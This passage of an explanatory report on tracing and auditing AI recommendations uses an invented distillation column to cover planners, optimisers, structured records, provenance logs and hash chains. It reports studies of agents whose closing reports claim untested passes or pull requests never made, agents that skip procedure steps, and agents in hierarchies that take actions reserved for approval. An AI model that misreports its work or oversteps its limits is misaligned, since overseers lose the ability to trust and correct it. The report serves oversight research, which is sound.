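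The method was tested on a simulated cleaning robot that checks a series of locations. When a user asks why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the explainer reports that there was garbage at the robot's location, that the plan for moving on did not apply because it requires a clean location, and that the robot was pursuing a chain of goals that included taking the garbage and carrying it away. It also reports that the robot had moved to this location because there was no garbage at the previous one at time 1. When a user asks why the robot did one thing rather than another, the explainer leaves out everything that would have supported both actions.

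The system is a prototype. Winikoff and colleagues translated the robot's trace into the explainer's format by hand for this test, although they say software can already extract the information needed. The explainer follows only simple inferences between beliefs and ignores some internal operations whose effects nobody has described. The researchers argue that these gaps can make an explanation less detailed but not false.

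Jason, the programming language in the test, selects the first plan in the programmer's list whose condition holds. The explainer can report that an earlier plan did not apply but, like MYCIN, it has no record of why the programmer put the plans in that order.

### Planners

A BDI agent of this kind chooses among plans that a programmer has written, whereas a planner works out the sequence of actions itself from a description of each action's conditions and effects. These descriptions also supply the reasons for each step. In the coffee example, Jo fetches a staff card because the kitchen machine will not work without one. A step is justified if it creates a condition that a later step needs or directly achieves part of the goal. A step that does neither is unnecessary, and the operator can remove it.

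Suppose the invented plant forbids any cut in steam until someone has confirmed the analyser's reading. A planner has to get the column down to 12.0 t/h as soon as possible. It proposes sending a sample to the laboratory, which takes 40 minutes, and then cutting the steam. The plan includes the sample because it confirms the reading, as the rule requires before the cut.

The operator may ask why the planner chose the sample rather than recalibrating the analyser. To answer, the planner makes recalibration compulsory and plans again. If recalibration takes 55 minutes, the new plan also works but starts the cut 15 minutes later. With steam at 30 euros a tonne, delaying a saving of 1.0 t/h by 15 minutes costs 7.50 euros. The operator can then decide whether recalibration is worth the 7.50 euros.

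If the operator asks why the plan doesn't cut the steam at once, requiring the planner to put that action first leaves no valid plan, because nothing has confirmed the reading. The explanation is then that the alternative breaks a rule, not that it is a worse plan. Occasionally the operator's alternative may be faster than the original plan, because many planners stop when they find a plan that works, without proving it is the best. The question can therefore improve the plan as well as explain it.

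Dennis and Oren mention earlier research that compares the original plan with hypothetical ones in a similar way. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) say that for this purpose an agent should store the alternatives it considered, its reasons for choosing among them, what it expected from each, and how events later departed from the plan. They knew of no system that met all their requirements. Stored alternatives matter most to an investigator, because running the planner again a month later, with new readings or a new version of the software, may produce a comparison that has little to do with the original decision.

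Both predictions in the comparison depend on the descriptions of the actions. If recalibration takes 20 minutes but an engineer entered 55 by mistake, the planner's answer would describe its choice correctly but mislead the operator about the plant.

### Optimisers

An optimiser looks for the numbers that give the best value of an objective without breaking any limit. At the invented column, with s for steam in tonnes per hour, the problem is:

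minimise 30 × s, subject to 2.3 − 0.15 × s ≤ 0.5

The limit requires s to be at least (2.3 − 0.5) ÷ 0.15 = 12.0. Because steam costs money, the optimiser recommends the lowest permitted value, 12.0 t/h. The cut from 13.0 t/h saves 30 euros an hour. A further cut to 11.5 t/h would save another 15 euros an hour but raise the impurity to 0.575%. The impurity limit prevents this further cut, so specialists call the limit "binding".

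The calculation also gives the limit's shadow price, which is the saving per unit of relaxation. Here it is 30 ÷ 0.15 = 200 euros an hour for each percentage point. Relaxing the limit by 0.1 percentage points, to 0.6%, would allow a flow of 11.33 t/h and save a further 20 euros an hour. Tightening it by the same amount would raise the lowest permitted flow to 12.67 t/h and cost 20 euros an hour. The shadow price helps to answer the operator's fourth question, what would have changed the recommendation.

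It also helps the approver to know which inputs affected the recommendation. Suppose the column needs at least 10.0 t/h of steam to work at all. This second limit is not binding at the recommended 12.0 t/h, so its shadow price is zero and a small change to it would change nothing. Doubling the price of steam would double the saving but leave the recommendation at 12.0 t/h, because any positive price makes the lowest permitted flow the best one.

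A shadow price applies only while the same limits remain binding. If the plant relaxed the impurity limit to 0.8%, the recommendation would fall to 10.0 t/h and reach the second limit, so relaxing the impurity limit further would save nothing.

#### A wrong model of the plant

These figures describe the plant only if the formula is right. Suppose the optimiser calculates the formula's constant, 2.3, from the analyser's reading and the current steam flow: 0.35 + 0.15 × 13.0 = 2.30. In the case of the stuck analyser, where the real impurity is 0.50%, the constant should be 2.45, and the lowest permitted flow is 13.0 t/h. The optimiser would still recommend 12.0 t/h and explain exactly why, including a binding limit and a shadow price.

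Makers of plant software now offer AI advisers that run calculations of this general kind on request. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* describes one from AspenTech. In a demonstration, a user asks why a crude oil unit is running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. The software takes a snapshot of the unit's automatic controller, simulates changes to each variable and ranks the results by how close they come to the target. AspenTech's chief technologist for AI says an operator can trace each option to the simulation that produced it.

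Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, told the magazine that when something happens that nobody can explain, "the operator is obligated to turn it off". Dow tried the AspenTech adviser in a couple of applications, and its specialists felt it added little to their existing monitoring tools. This is one company's experience with an early product, and experienced engineers were the least likely to need help.

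Ashcraft's other worry applies to any optimiser. A unit can fall short because of a dirty heat exchanger, an instrument that is starting to clog or a change in the feed, and the same adjustment may seem to correct the problem in each case. Even if a simulation shows that the adjustment would raise production, the operator still needs to find out what went wrong.

### Learned policies and reward decomposition

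Some systems have no written rules or formula that could explain a choice. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The result is a policy, which selects an action for each situation and is often stored in a neural network. Many such programs estimate Q(s,a), the total future reward expected from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. They then choose the action with the highest value.

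A single total says nothing about objectives. If the designers built the reward by adding separate parts, one for each objective c, the program can learn a separate value for each part:

Q(s,a) = sum over c of Qc(s,a)

The method is called reward decomposition, and Sado and colleagues list it among notable ways to explain learned behaviour. The sum is correct only if every part is calculated for the same future actions. If the value for steam were calculated as if the program would go on putting steam savings above everything else, and the value for purity as if it would put purity above everything else, the two values would describe different futures and could not be added.

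The following invented values, in euros over the next hour, compare three actions at the column with staying at 13.0 t/h:

| Action | Steam saved | Purity | Smooth running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 13.0 t/h | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut to 12.0 t/h | 30 | −4 | −6 | 20 |
| Cut to 11.5 t/h | 45 | −60 | −9 | −24 |

The program recommends 12.0 t/h because it has the highest total. Compared with 11.5 t/h, that rate saves 15 euros less on steam but gains 56 on purity and 3 on smooth running. Purity alone outweighs the loss, so an explanation can leave out smooth running. Researchers call the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages a "minimal sufficient explanation". The minimal sufficient explanation for choosing 12.0 t/h over staying at 13.0 t/h is the 30 euros saved on steam, which outweighs losses of 10.

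The operator learns from this which objective decided the matter, and the explanation is accurate because the program added up these same values. But a neural network, not a rule or formula, estimated the −60 for purity, so the operator cannot follow it back to the analyser reading as a doctor could follow MYCIN's conclusions back to an answer. The estimate may also be poor in situations that were rare in training, such as a new feed. Designers also have to separate the objectives before training, because a program that learned only from a combined reward has no separate values to report.

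### Objectives that nobody wrote down

An optimiser that follows the objective of step 7 exactly will hold the column at the impurity limit of 0.50%. If the real impurity varies evenly around the prediction, the product will be over the limit about half the time. An operator who prefers 12.5 t/h wants some room for error, which is sensible but was never included in the objective. The optimiser's explanation therefore cannot include it, and an operator who rejects the recommendation may appear to be wasting steam.

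At 12.5 t/h the impurity is 0.425%, which is 0.075 points below the limit. At the shadow price of 200 euros an hour per point, the unwritten aim of keeping a safety margin costs 0.075 × 200 = 15 euros an hour. The plant's managers can decide whether the margin is worth that much. If they write a limit of 0.425% into step 7, the optimiser will recommend 12.5 t/h, and its explanation will cite the new limit.

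Other aims depend on knowledge that instruments don't supply. Dave Strobhar, an expert on the design of operators' work, told Chemical Processing about two operators who faced equipment failures on the same type of unit. When a cooling fan belt broke, the first operator realised that the automatic control system would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. This operator adjusted the system's model to hold the feed steady during the repair and had the unit back to normal within 20 minutes. The second operator saw the feed rate fall and could say only that the control system had done it. A trace of the controller's calculation could have led the second operator to the reading that caused the cut, and from there to the failed equipment.

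## Tying a language model's recommendation to a step and an objective

An optimiser contains its objective as a formula and calculates its recommendation from it. A language model receives the objective as text, in the same prompt as the readings, the procedure and the shift note. It has no separate store of goals that an operator could check to see which one produced the answer. The organisation therefore has to link the recommendation to its step and objective outside the model. Workflow software tracks the current step and its objective, and the model enters its recommendation on a form with fixed fields.

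### The structured record

Published designs for agents already contain parts of such a form. *Auditable Agents* (2026) labels each action with its phase of work and a chain of responsibility back to whoever started the task. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives an example log entry that includes an identifier for the authorised aim and the policy decision that allowed the action.

At the invented column, the software can fill in the process step and the objective before it calls the model, because the operator has already opened step 7 and the plant has written down what that step is for. The objective needs a version number as well as a name, so that an investigator who reads the record next year can tell whether the 0.5% limit or a later, stricter one applied at the time.

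The next field is the observation that prompted the recommendation. The software can copy the analyser's reading and its time from the plant's data, but the claim that this reading prompted the cut, rather than something else in the prompt, can only come from the model. The proposed change also comes from the model, but nobody needs to doubt that the model proposed it, since it is the recommendation itself.

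The remaining fields let the operator judge the proposal. They hold the limits checked, the expected effect with a deadline, the best alternative that the model rejected, and the conditions under which the recommendation lapses. The whole record for the invented example could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Process step | Step 7, "return to normal operation after a feed change" | Recorded |
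| Objective | Step 7, version 3: least steam with impurity at or below 0.5% | Recorded |
| Observation | Analyser read 0.35% at 14:00, steam at 13.0 t/h | Values recorded, relevance declared |
| Proposed change | Cut steam from 13.0 to 12.0 t/h | Old flow recorded, new flow from the model |
| Limits checked | Predicted impurity 0.50%, limit 0.5% | Recorded, if software does the calculation |
| Expected effect | Analyser reads 0.50% by 15:00 | Declared |
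| Best rejected alternative | 12.5 t/h: impurity 0.425%, but 0.5 t/h more steam | Declared |
| Lapses if | No approval by 14:30, another feed change, or a reading above 0.35% before the cut | Declared |

### Which fields to leave to the model

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a simple way to divide the work. Its engineers were building a system to turn the logs of an operational shift into structured summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. They first gave a language model the whole log and asked it for the whole summary. Every output was in the correct format, but none filled in all the required sections.

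The engineers then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value already existed in the input. Over half did, including timestamps, entry numbers, severity levels and the operator's descriptions, and software now copies those values. The model answers only the questions that need interpretation, such as what type of event an entry describes, and attaches each answer to the log entry's number. When the software merges the copied values with the model's output, it always keeps the source value if the two differ. For example, if the model has returned a different severity level, the software keeps the operator's and logs the discrepancy.

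This raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions, so a reader could not tell a quiet shift from a software fault. The engineers then made the system record what it had examined and that it had found nothing, and the share rose to 100%. The same rule would suit the column's record, where an empty "limits checked" field could mean that no limit applied or that nobody had checked.

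The 100% figure measures completeness, not truth, and comes from a test on 15 synthetic logs. Microsoft also describes the last stage, in which the model links each conclusion to the log entries behind it, as the least validated. The model adds these links after finishing the summary, so they are declared links, even though each points to a real entry.

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) have the agent write a fuller record, with an intent, an observation and an inference at every step. They acknowledge that this account may be coherent without matching how the agent reached its decision, so separate software captures the tool calls and a script compares them with the account. This check catches an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn, but it does not show why the agent chose to search. Vispute and Kadam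 have not yet published a full evaluation.

### Checking the declared fields

A declared field is still useful if someone can test it. To test the limit, the software puts 12.0 t/h into the formula and compares the result, 0.50%, with the objective, so the operator does not have to rely on the model's own record of the check.

The expected effect needs a number and a deadline, because "impurity will stay acceptable" is too vague to check. If the analyser reads 0.58% at 15:00 instead of the predicted 0.50%, the formula, the feed or an instrument needs attention. The prediction can also expose the stuck analyser from the earlier example. After the cut, a working analyser's reading should rise from 0.35% to 0.50%, so one that still reads 0.35% at 15:00 is suspect. Without the recorded prediction, that steady reading would look reassuring. The discovery still comes late, because by then the column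 has been making product with 0.65% impurity.

Operators should not treat the prediction as a reason to approve. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents developing algorithms had to predict a range for each algorithm's score beforehand. The actual score fell within that range only 32–61% of the time, depending on the set-up, and most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic. The predictions did not improve during a run, even though the agents had a history of their earlier ones. A plant that records each prediction and its outcome can at least learn how far off its own assistant tends to be.

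The rejected alternative is harder to check. Nobody can tell from the form whether the model considered 12.5 t/h before choosing or added it afterwards to fill the space, even though software can confirm that this flow would give 0.425% and the operator may well prefer it. Requiring the model to cite evidence against the alternative helps. In a worked example from Vispute and Kadam, an agent investigating a database failure rules out a network fault because "All nodes reachable", and cites its first step. That step only looked up the machines' addresses, which does not show that they can be reached. A reader can spot the weak inference because the agent cited the step.

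Software can enforce lapse conditions once they are on the form. The recommended 12.0 t/h leaves no margin, so if the analyser reading rises to 0.38% while the operator is busy elsewhere, the same cut would lead to 0.53%. The software can detect the rise and withdraw the recommendation, but it cannot determine whether the model listed every condition that matters.

### The same record with a different driver

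Suppose the assistant made the recommendation only because of the shift note, and would otherwise have left the steam at 13.0 t/h. The record would look the same. The software would still enter step 7 and its objective, because it takes both from the procedure. The analyser would still read 0.35%, the proposed flow would still be 12.0 t/h, and the limit check would still pass. The model could write the same expected effect, alternative and lapse conditions, since they follow from the formula.

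The objective field therefore holds the objective the plant assigned, which may not be the one that shaped the answer. Vispute and Kadam make a similar point about tool calls. One agent may check a database component because it is working through the system layer by layer, and another because of a code in the error message, yet both make the same call and get the same result.

The record still protects the operator from some of the harm the note could cause. If the assistant follows the note tomorrow and proposes 11.5 t/h, the limit check will stop it. Finding out whether the note drove today's recommendation would require a counterfactual test.

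### Agents' plans and closing reports

Many agents already write a plan before they start and a report when they finish, so an organisation might hope to use these instead of a form. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) tested how well such plans and reports match what the agents did. They analysed 355,942 tool calls from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The scaffold, the software that runs the agent, logged the calls, so the agent did not write that part of the record.

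The researchers sorted planned steps, logged actions and reported actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then compared the three sequences using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of types that appears in both sequences in the same order:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

repair = LCS(report, plan) ÷ length of report − LCS(report, log) ÷ length of report

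Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads two files, edits one and stops. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1/3. If the report claims reading, editing and testing, all three claims match the plan but only two match the log. Repair is therefore 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the work.

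In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and mean divergence was 0.36. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code, so it was not a sign of bad work.

Reports referred to an average of only 9.4% of the logged actions, mostly because the reports were short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Because the method matched each claim to at most one action, a typical report could not have covered more than about 7% of the actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone, it scored 0.20 out of a perfect 1.

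The median repair value was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55), which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret as reports drifting back towards plans that the agents had abandoned. Part of this relationship follows from the definitions, because repair can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan. If the log contains the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. The researchers controlled for sequence length, but that does not remove this constraint, so the correlation is weaker evidence of drift than it appears.

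In one report, an agent stated "All tests pass" although it had only searched through the test files and never run them. In another, the agent claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but the log contained no command that would have done so. Nobody knows how common such claims are. The researchers had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its judgments by hand. The model judged 67% of those claims to be supported and the human coder 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's totals.

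All the sessions involved coding agents, and 83% used the same scaffold. Even so, the study gives a plant good reason to use the log, rather than the assistant's closing report, to determine which actions were completed. A statement such as "impurity is within the limit" should come with the reading that confirmed it.

### Skipped and merged steps

A recorded step identifier shows which step the software had open, but not whether the assistant did what that step requires. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent completes a task without following the proper procedure. This was the dominant failure in tests of GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

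One remedy is to give the model one step of the procedure at a time. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) had a server release each instruction only after the model had reported the result of the previous one. They compared this with putting the full procedure in the prompt, in 15,475 trials with four models on tasks from 13 business areas. When vetting business customers with the full procedure in the prompt, the models bypassed the prescribed checks in 31–49% of the trials they answered correctly, depending on the model. Step-by-step release reduced this to 0–8%. Across all trials, it raised the share in which a model followed the procedure from 76–95% to 95–99%.

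Schabert and Peters counted a model as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools, in any order and whether or not it used the results. When they required every expected tool, two of the four models scored slightly worse with step-by-step release. The server's record is therefore reliable evidence of which instruction the model had received, but less reliable evidence that the model carried it out.

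Models can also merge steps. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that models sometimes packed several subtasks into one request. If the assistant at the column combined step 7 with an earlier step that confirms the column has settled, one entry would cover both, and the operator could not tell whether the confirmation took place.

*ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for such gaps by listing the obligations that apply to the case and matching each one to the trace. This distinguishes a missing check from a wrong branch, a wrong order or an extra action. Given a correct list and a correct account of the run, the method found every fault the researchers planted, while language models that judged the output or the trace missed many. The method became less reliable when a language model had to extract the list and the account from text.

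### Conflicting and convenient objectives

Two objectives can apply at once. The shift note and step 7 agree on any cut down to 12.0 t/h and conflict below that. An agent can also put its own subtask ahead of the overall goal, which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls goal drift. In one of its cases, an agent that verified answers put too much weight on accepting only answers that were beyond doubt. At the column, such an agent might keep requesting laboratory samples while the plant wasted steam. The organisation has to rank the objectives in advance, or the form has to show both and leave the choice to the operator.

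Old instructions cause a similar problem. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models' average task score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more information that the user had since replaced or withdrawn. On another set of tasks, keeping an explicit list of current requirements raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. A note about "this week" should therefore carry an expiry date, so software can remove it from the prompt when the week is over.

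A model that fills in the objective itself can choose one that suits an action it has already selected. When Raval and colleagues asked language models to explain a grid controller's wrong actions, the models presented those actions as caution about costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast. Any of these could pass for an objective. The software should therefore enter the objective first and make the model justify its proposal against that wording.

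*OverAct* (2026) tested a related procedure, in which a model had to tie each planned tool call to specific words in the user's request before acting. This cut excess calls by 28%. Longer justifications did no better than short ones, so the benefit did not come just from writing more. The reduction was only 18% in a pilot where the tools' descriptions no longer shared words with typical requests, which suggests that models were partly matching vocabulary. One model, DeepSeek-v3, made more excess calls under the procedure, though it had made very few without it.

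### Tasks passed from agent to agent

Some systems divide a task among several agents. A lead agent writes instructions for the others, which may know only what those instructions contain. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent worked from a lead agent's written instructions, and the exact names of required data fields went missing in about 10% of builds, although the strongest models avoided the problem. Information can also get lost on the way back to the lead agent. *Lost in Delegation* describes an agent that could not open a World Bank page because the site barred automated visitors. The lead agent would learn this only if the other agent reported it. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes cases where agents delegated work in the wrong order or not at all.

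*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents took actions that a user had reserved for approval. Each of its 600 office tasks combined work to be done with reserved actions. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter but need approval to fax it, even though it had access to the fax tool. A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. The figure rose to 2.7% with one layer of supervising agents and 19.8% with three. The supervised agents had received the goal without the restriction, and they completed the work more often than a single agent did.

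In the experiment, more than seven in ten losses of the restriction occurred at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead assumes, for illustration, that each handoff loses 3% of the user's intent, so that five handoffs lose 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Deeper hierarchies in the experiment did not lose the restriction more often, but they had more agents in a position to act without it. When GPT-5.6 Sol led copies of itself in a hierarchy, 1.0% of tasks involved a reserved action, compared with 24.9% when it led the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano.

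The restrictions in these tasks were permissions rather than physical limits, but losing a limit in the same way would be serious at the column. If a lead agent asks another agent to "find the lowest steam flow", it passes on the aim of step 7 without the impurity limit, and the second agent then pursues much the same objective as the one in the shift note.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes giving each agent a mandate that records its purpose, scope, authority and duration, and whether it may pass the task on. The mandate must stay intact when the task is handed from one agent to another. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing a user's restrictions. Passing a set of permissions down the chain stopped the actions the user had reserved, but the agents narrowed the permissions so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required. Checking each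 call against the user's original request let some reserved actions through but blocked at most 3.5% of required calls. For the column, this favours passing along only the objective's identifier and having the software check the final proposal against the plant's own text of that objective.

### How much structure an agent needs

People use language models partly because they can change course when something unexpected turns up, and a fixed sequence of steps prevents that. Schabert and Peters found that releasing the steps one at a time lowered the overall accuracy of the three more capable models by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points, though some of the lost answers had bypassed the procedure. The harm was greater where the right path depended on what came later. In video classification, the share of trials with a correct answer that also followed the procedure fell by an average of 21.6 percentage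 points. The method also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much to run. Only the smallest model clearly improved, apparently because it had trouble following a long procedure on its own.

The organisation can answer this objection by requiring the structure only where a person has to approve an action. In *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, the design researcher Yocco recommends sorting an agent's actions by their impact and by how easily someone can undo them. Renaming a file needs only a log entry, while deleting a server needs an explanation and explicit permission beforehand. At one insurance company, an agent generated more than 50 log events per claim, and the designers showed customers only the few that affected their payout. Yocco bases this advice on experience with such projects, not on a controlled comparison. In the column example, the assistant could read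 manuals and search old records in any order, and would have to complete the form only when it proposed to change the steam.

An agent with that freedom can still reach the approval point without having made the necessary checks, as the models that vetted business customers often did. The form must therefore include evidence of those checks. If the plant requires someone to confirm the analyser's reading before any cut, the software can withhold the recommendation from the operator until the log contains that confirmation. The assistant can still decide when to request it.

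## Recording how a recommendation came about

The structured record for step 7 holds the assistant's proposal and the objective the plant assigned, but not everything the model received before it filled in the fields. To reconstruct the recommendation later, or to test what influenced it, a person needs a fuller log from the software around the model.

### What the log has to contain

Suppose a customer complains about the invented column's product a month after the operator approved the cut to 12.0 t/h. By then a colleague has edited the shift note, the plant has issued version 4 of the objective, and the supplier has replaced the model. An investigator can reconstruct the recommendation only if the log preserved the following as they were at the time:

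- the exact text the model received, including its standing instructions and the order of the documents;
- the versions of the model, its settings and the surrounding software;
- every tool call with its full arguments and result, including calls that failed;
- whatever the assistant read from or wrote to memory, which is text that an agent saves in one run for use in later ones;
- what the operator saw on the screen;
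- the operator's decision, its time and the steam flow that the plant finally set.

A log that records only a document's name doesn't show which parts of the text the model received. For example, if the week's shift notes run to forty pages and the software passes only the last ten to the model, someone who sees "shift notes" in the log could wrongly assume that the model received an instruction on page 3.

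An input can still influence a recommendation after someone removes it if the assistant has saved its content to memory. If the assistant saved "management wants less steam" from a shift note on Monday and the software retrieves that line on Thursday, removing the note from Thursday's inputs does not remove its influence.

The screen can differ from the model's answer. The assistant may have written that the predicted impurity was 0.50%, with no margin, while the operator saw only a green "within limit" label. Without a copy of the screen, an investigator might wrongly conclude that the operator had ignored a warning.

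The temperature setting controls how random the model's choice of words is. If the choice is partly random, the same prompt may produce a recommendation of 12.0 t/h on one run and 12.5 t/h on the next. With a good log, an investigator can establish what the model received and produced at the time, even if nobody can reproduce the answer.

Software built for this purpose can still leave gaps. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a decision framework that could trace 98.6% of 500 simulated decisions back to sensor data. In the other seven, a link was corrupted while the software combined sensor data or was lost because of the timing of log writes. The researchers chose which faults to simulate, so the figure does not predict how a real plant's log would perform.

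### Timed events

Software engineers usually collect such information as a series of timed events. In OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for monitoring software, the record of one operation is called a span. Each span has an identifier, start and end times, and a link to the larger operation it belongs to. All spans from one run share a trace identifier.

In the invented plant, a span for the whole recommendation might last from 14:01:00 to 14:01:20. It would contain a two-second span for reading the analyser, a one-second span for fetching the shift note and a twelve-second span for the model call. These records make it easy to find a tool that failed or took too long.

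OpenTelemetry also has naming conventions for generative AI, so that different products can store a model's name, for example, in the same field. The project still labelled these conventions as under development in 2025, and field names could change between versions, so a plant should log which version it follows.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) applies spans to language-model agents. Its software wraps each of the agent's functions. When the agent calls a function, the wrapper logs the start, runs the function, and then logs the result and the time taken, or the error if it fails.

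AgentTrace sorts its records into three types. "Operational" records cover function calls, and "contextual" records cover traffic with outside systems such as databases and websites. "Cognitive" records hold the exchange with the language model, including any reasoning text the software can extract. Shared identifiers connect reasoning to the function call during which the model wrote it. Any reasons in the "cognitive" records are still declared links, despite the name.

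Two of AgentTrace's design choices would matter at the column. It stores summaries of arguments and results, which saves space but could drop the one line of a shift note that mattered. It also keeps the agent running when logging fails. That suits a company that mainly needs to keep a service running, but a recommendation could reach the operator with part of its record missing. A plant could instead withhold the recommendation until the log entry is safely stored. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no measurements of it, or of how much of a run their software captures.

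### Joining the events into a graph

Spans show that the model call took place during a certain run, but not necessarily which data went into it and what came out. Provenance standards cover this. The best known is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body behind many web standards, published in 2013. It has three basic kinds of item:

- an entity is a piece of data or another thing, such as the analyser reading;
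- an activity is something that happens and uses or generates entities, such as a model call;
- an agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity. The word is broader here than in AI and includes people and organisations.

A small PROV graph of the invented example would contain these links, starting from the action and going backwards:

1. The operator's approval generated the instruction to set the steam to 12.0 t/h. It used the recommendation on the screen.
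2. The model call generated the recommendation. It used the procedure, version 3 of the objective, the 14:00 analyser reading and the shift note.
3. The analyser's measurement generated the reading, and a colleague's writing generated the note.
4. The operator was responsible for the approval, the assistant for the model call and the colleague for the note.

An investigator can follow the links from the instruction back to the reading, or from the reading forward. If a technician finds that the analyser has been stuck since Tuesday, the plant can find every recommendation that used the analyser's readings since then.

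*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to language-model agents. It adds items for tool runs, model calls, prompts, responses, and model details such as provider, name and temperature.

Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Sensors collect data on each layer of metal, a physics model simulates the options for the next layer, and another program scores them. An agent then prompts the language model GPT-4o to choose one. Each decision influences the next, so a mistake on layer 2 can affect all the layers above it, and a print may have thousands of layers.

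Souza and colleagues use the graph to answer five kinds of question:

- Which inputs, back to the very first, led to this decision?
- What options did the agent have at layer 2, and what reasoning did it give?
- What were the prompt and the response behind a surprising decision?
- Which later activities did a decision influence?
- Where did faulty data come from, and how far did it spread?

Software can answer these questions by following links, but the answers can show less than the wording of the questions suggests. The answer about the agent's reasoning is the model's own response. The answer about influence includes every later step that used the decision, even if the decision did not change that step. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They ran the queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation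 was not finished. They do not report how often users found the true source of an error.

### Nine relations between data and events

Wang and colleagues, whose survey distinguishes recorded, inferred and declared links, also build on PROV. They represent an agent's run as a graph with two kinds of node. Evidence units, such as readings, notes or claims, have content that someone can compare with other content. Execution units, such as tool calls, are events with an actor and a time. Each link between nodes carries one of nine relations, which they group into four families by the kind of evidence that establishes the relation.

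| Family | Relation | Example from the invented column | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use | The model call received the analyser reading | From the log |
| Procedural | Generate | The model call produced the recommendation | From the log |
| Procedural | Update | Version 3 of the objective replaced version 2 | From the log, if the plant numbers its versions |
| Content derivation | Derive | The predicted 0.50% comes from putting 12.0 t/h into the formula | By checking that one content is a transformation of the other |
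| Causal | Trigger | Opening step 7 started the assistant's run | From the log if software starts the run automatically, otherwise by a test |
| Causal | Depend-on | Without the reading, the assistant would have proposed a different flow | By a test or by tracking the flow of information |
| Semantic support | Support | The reading and the formula justify the claim that there is room to cut | By comparing the contents |
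| Semantic support | Contradict | A laboratory sample shows 0.50% and the analyser 0.35% | By comparing the contents |
| Semantic support | Invalidate | A technician reports that the analyser is stuck, so nobody should rely on its reading | By comparing the contents and checking the report's date and authority |

With separate families of links, an investigator can distinguish what caused a recommendation from what justifies it. If the shift note caused the recommendation but did not justify it, the note would have a depend-on link but no support link.

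Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out a "came before" relation. The graph stores times with the events, but it does not link two events just because one came before the other.

The log does narrow the search, however. If the recommendation depended on a stored item, that item must be among those the run used. An investigator can rule out the shift note if a complete log shows that it reached neither the prompt nor the assistant's memory. If the note did reach the prompt, it may have influenced the recommendation, but the log doesn't prove that it did.

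More detailed logging doesn't help with this, so Wang and colleagues recommend that an organisation that wants an auditable agent log whole steps, rather than logging every word the model reads and writes as a separate event. They recommend spending the rest of the budget on the means to run counterfactual tests and on an agreed procedure by which people judge whether evidence supports a claim. For the column, that means saving enough data to repeat the run without the shift note.

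The survey covers 71 works and identifies three gaps. Few systems combine detailed links with several uses, such as checking claims, finding faults and repairing the damage. None of the benchmarks in its catalogue of 25 entries tests the complete chain of links, so none could show that a supplier's tracing works from end to end. Few descriptions of tracing systems report any protection against someone changing the record afterwards.

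These findings apply to the works the researchers found by following citations from 15 starting points, not to the whole field. The researchers screened and rated the works without an independent second coder, and 17 of the 71 works, including AgentTrace, had not been peer reviewed.

### Protecting the log against changes

After a bad batch, the owner of a log may have a reason to alter it. Somebody at the invented plant could change the recorded reading from 0.35% to 0.45% to make it look as if the assistant had ignored a high value. A hash chain can expose such a change. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from some content. In a chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's hash.

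In a toy hash chain, each entry is a whole number. To calculate a new hash, the system multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first entry has no previous hash, so the system uses 0.

| Entry | As a number | Hash | Hash if the reading becomes 0.45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam is 13.0 t/h | 130 | 33 | 33 |
| Analyser reads 0.35% | 35 | 74 | 84 |
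| Assistant proposes 12.0 t/h | 120 | 84 | 87 |
| Operator approves | 1 | 65 | 95 |

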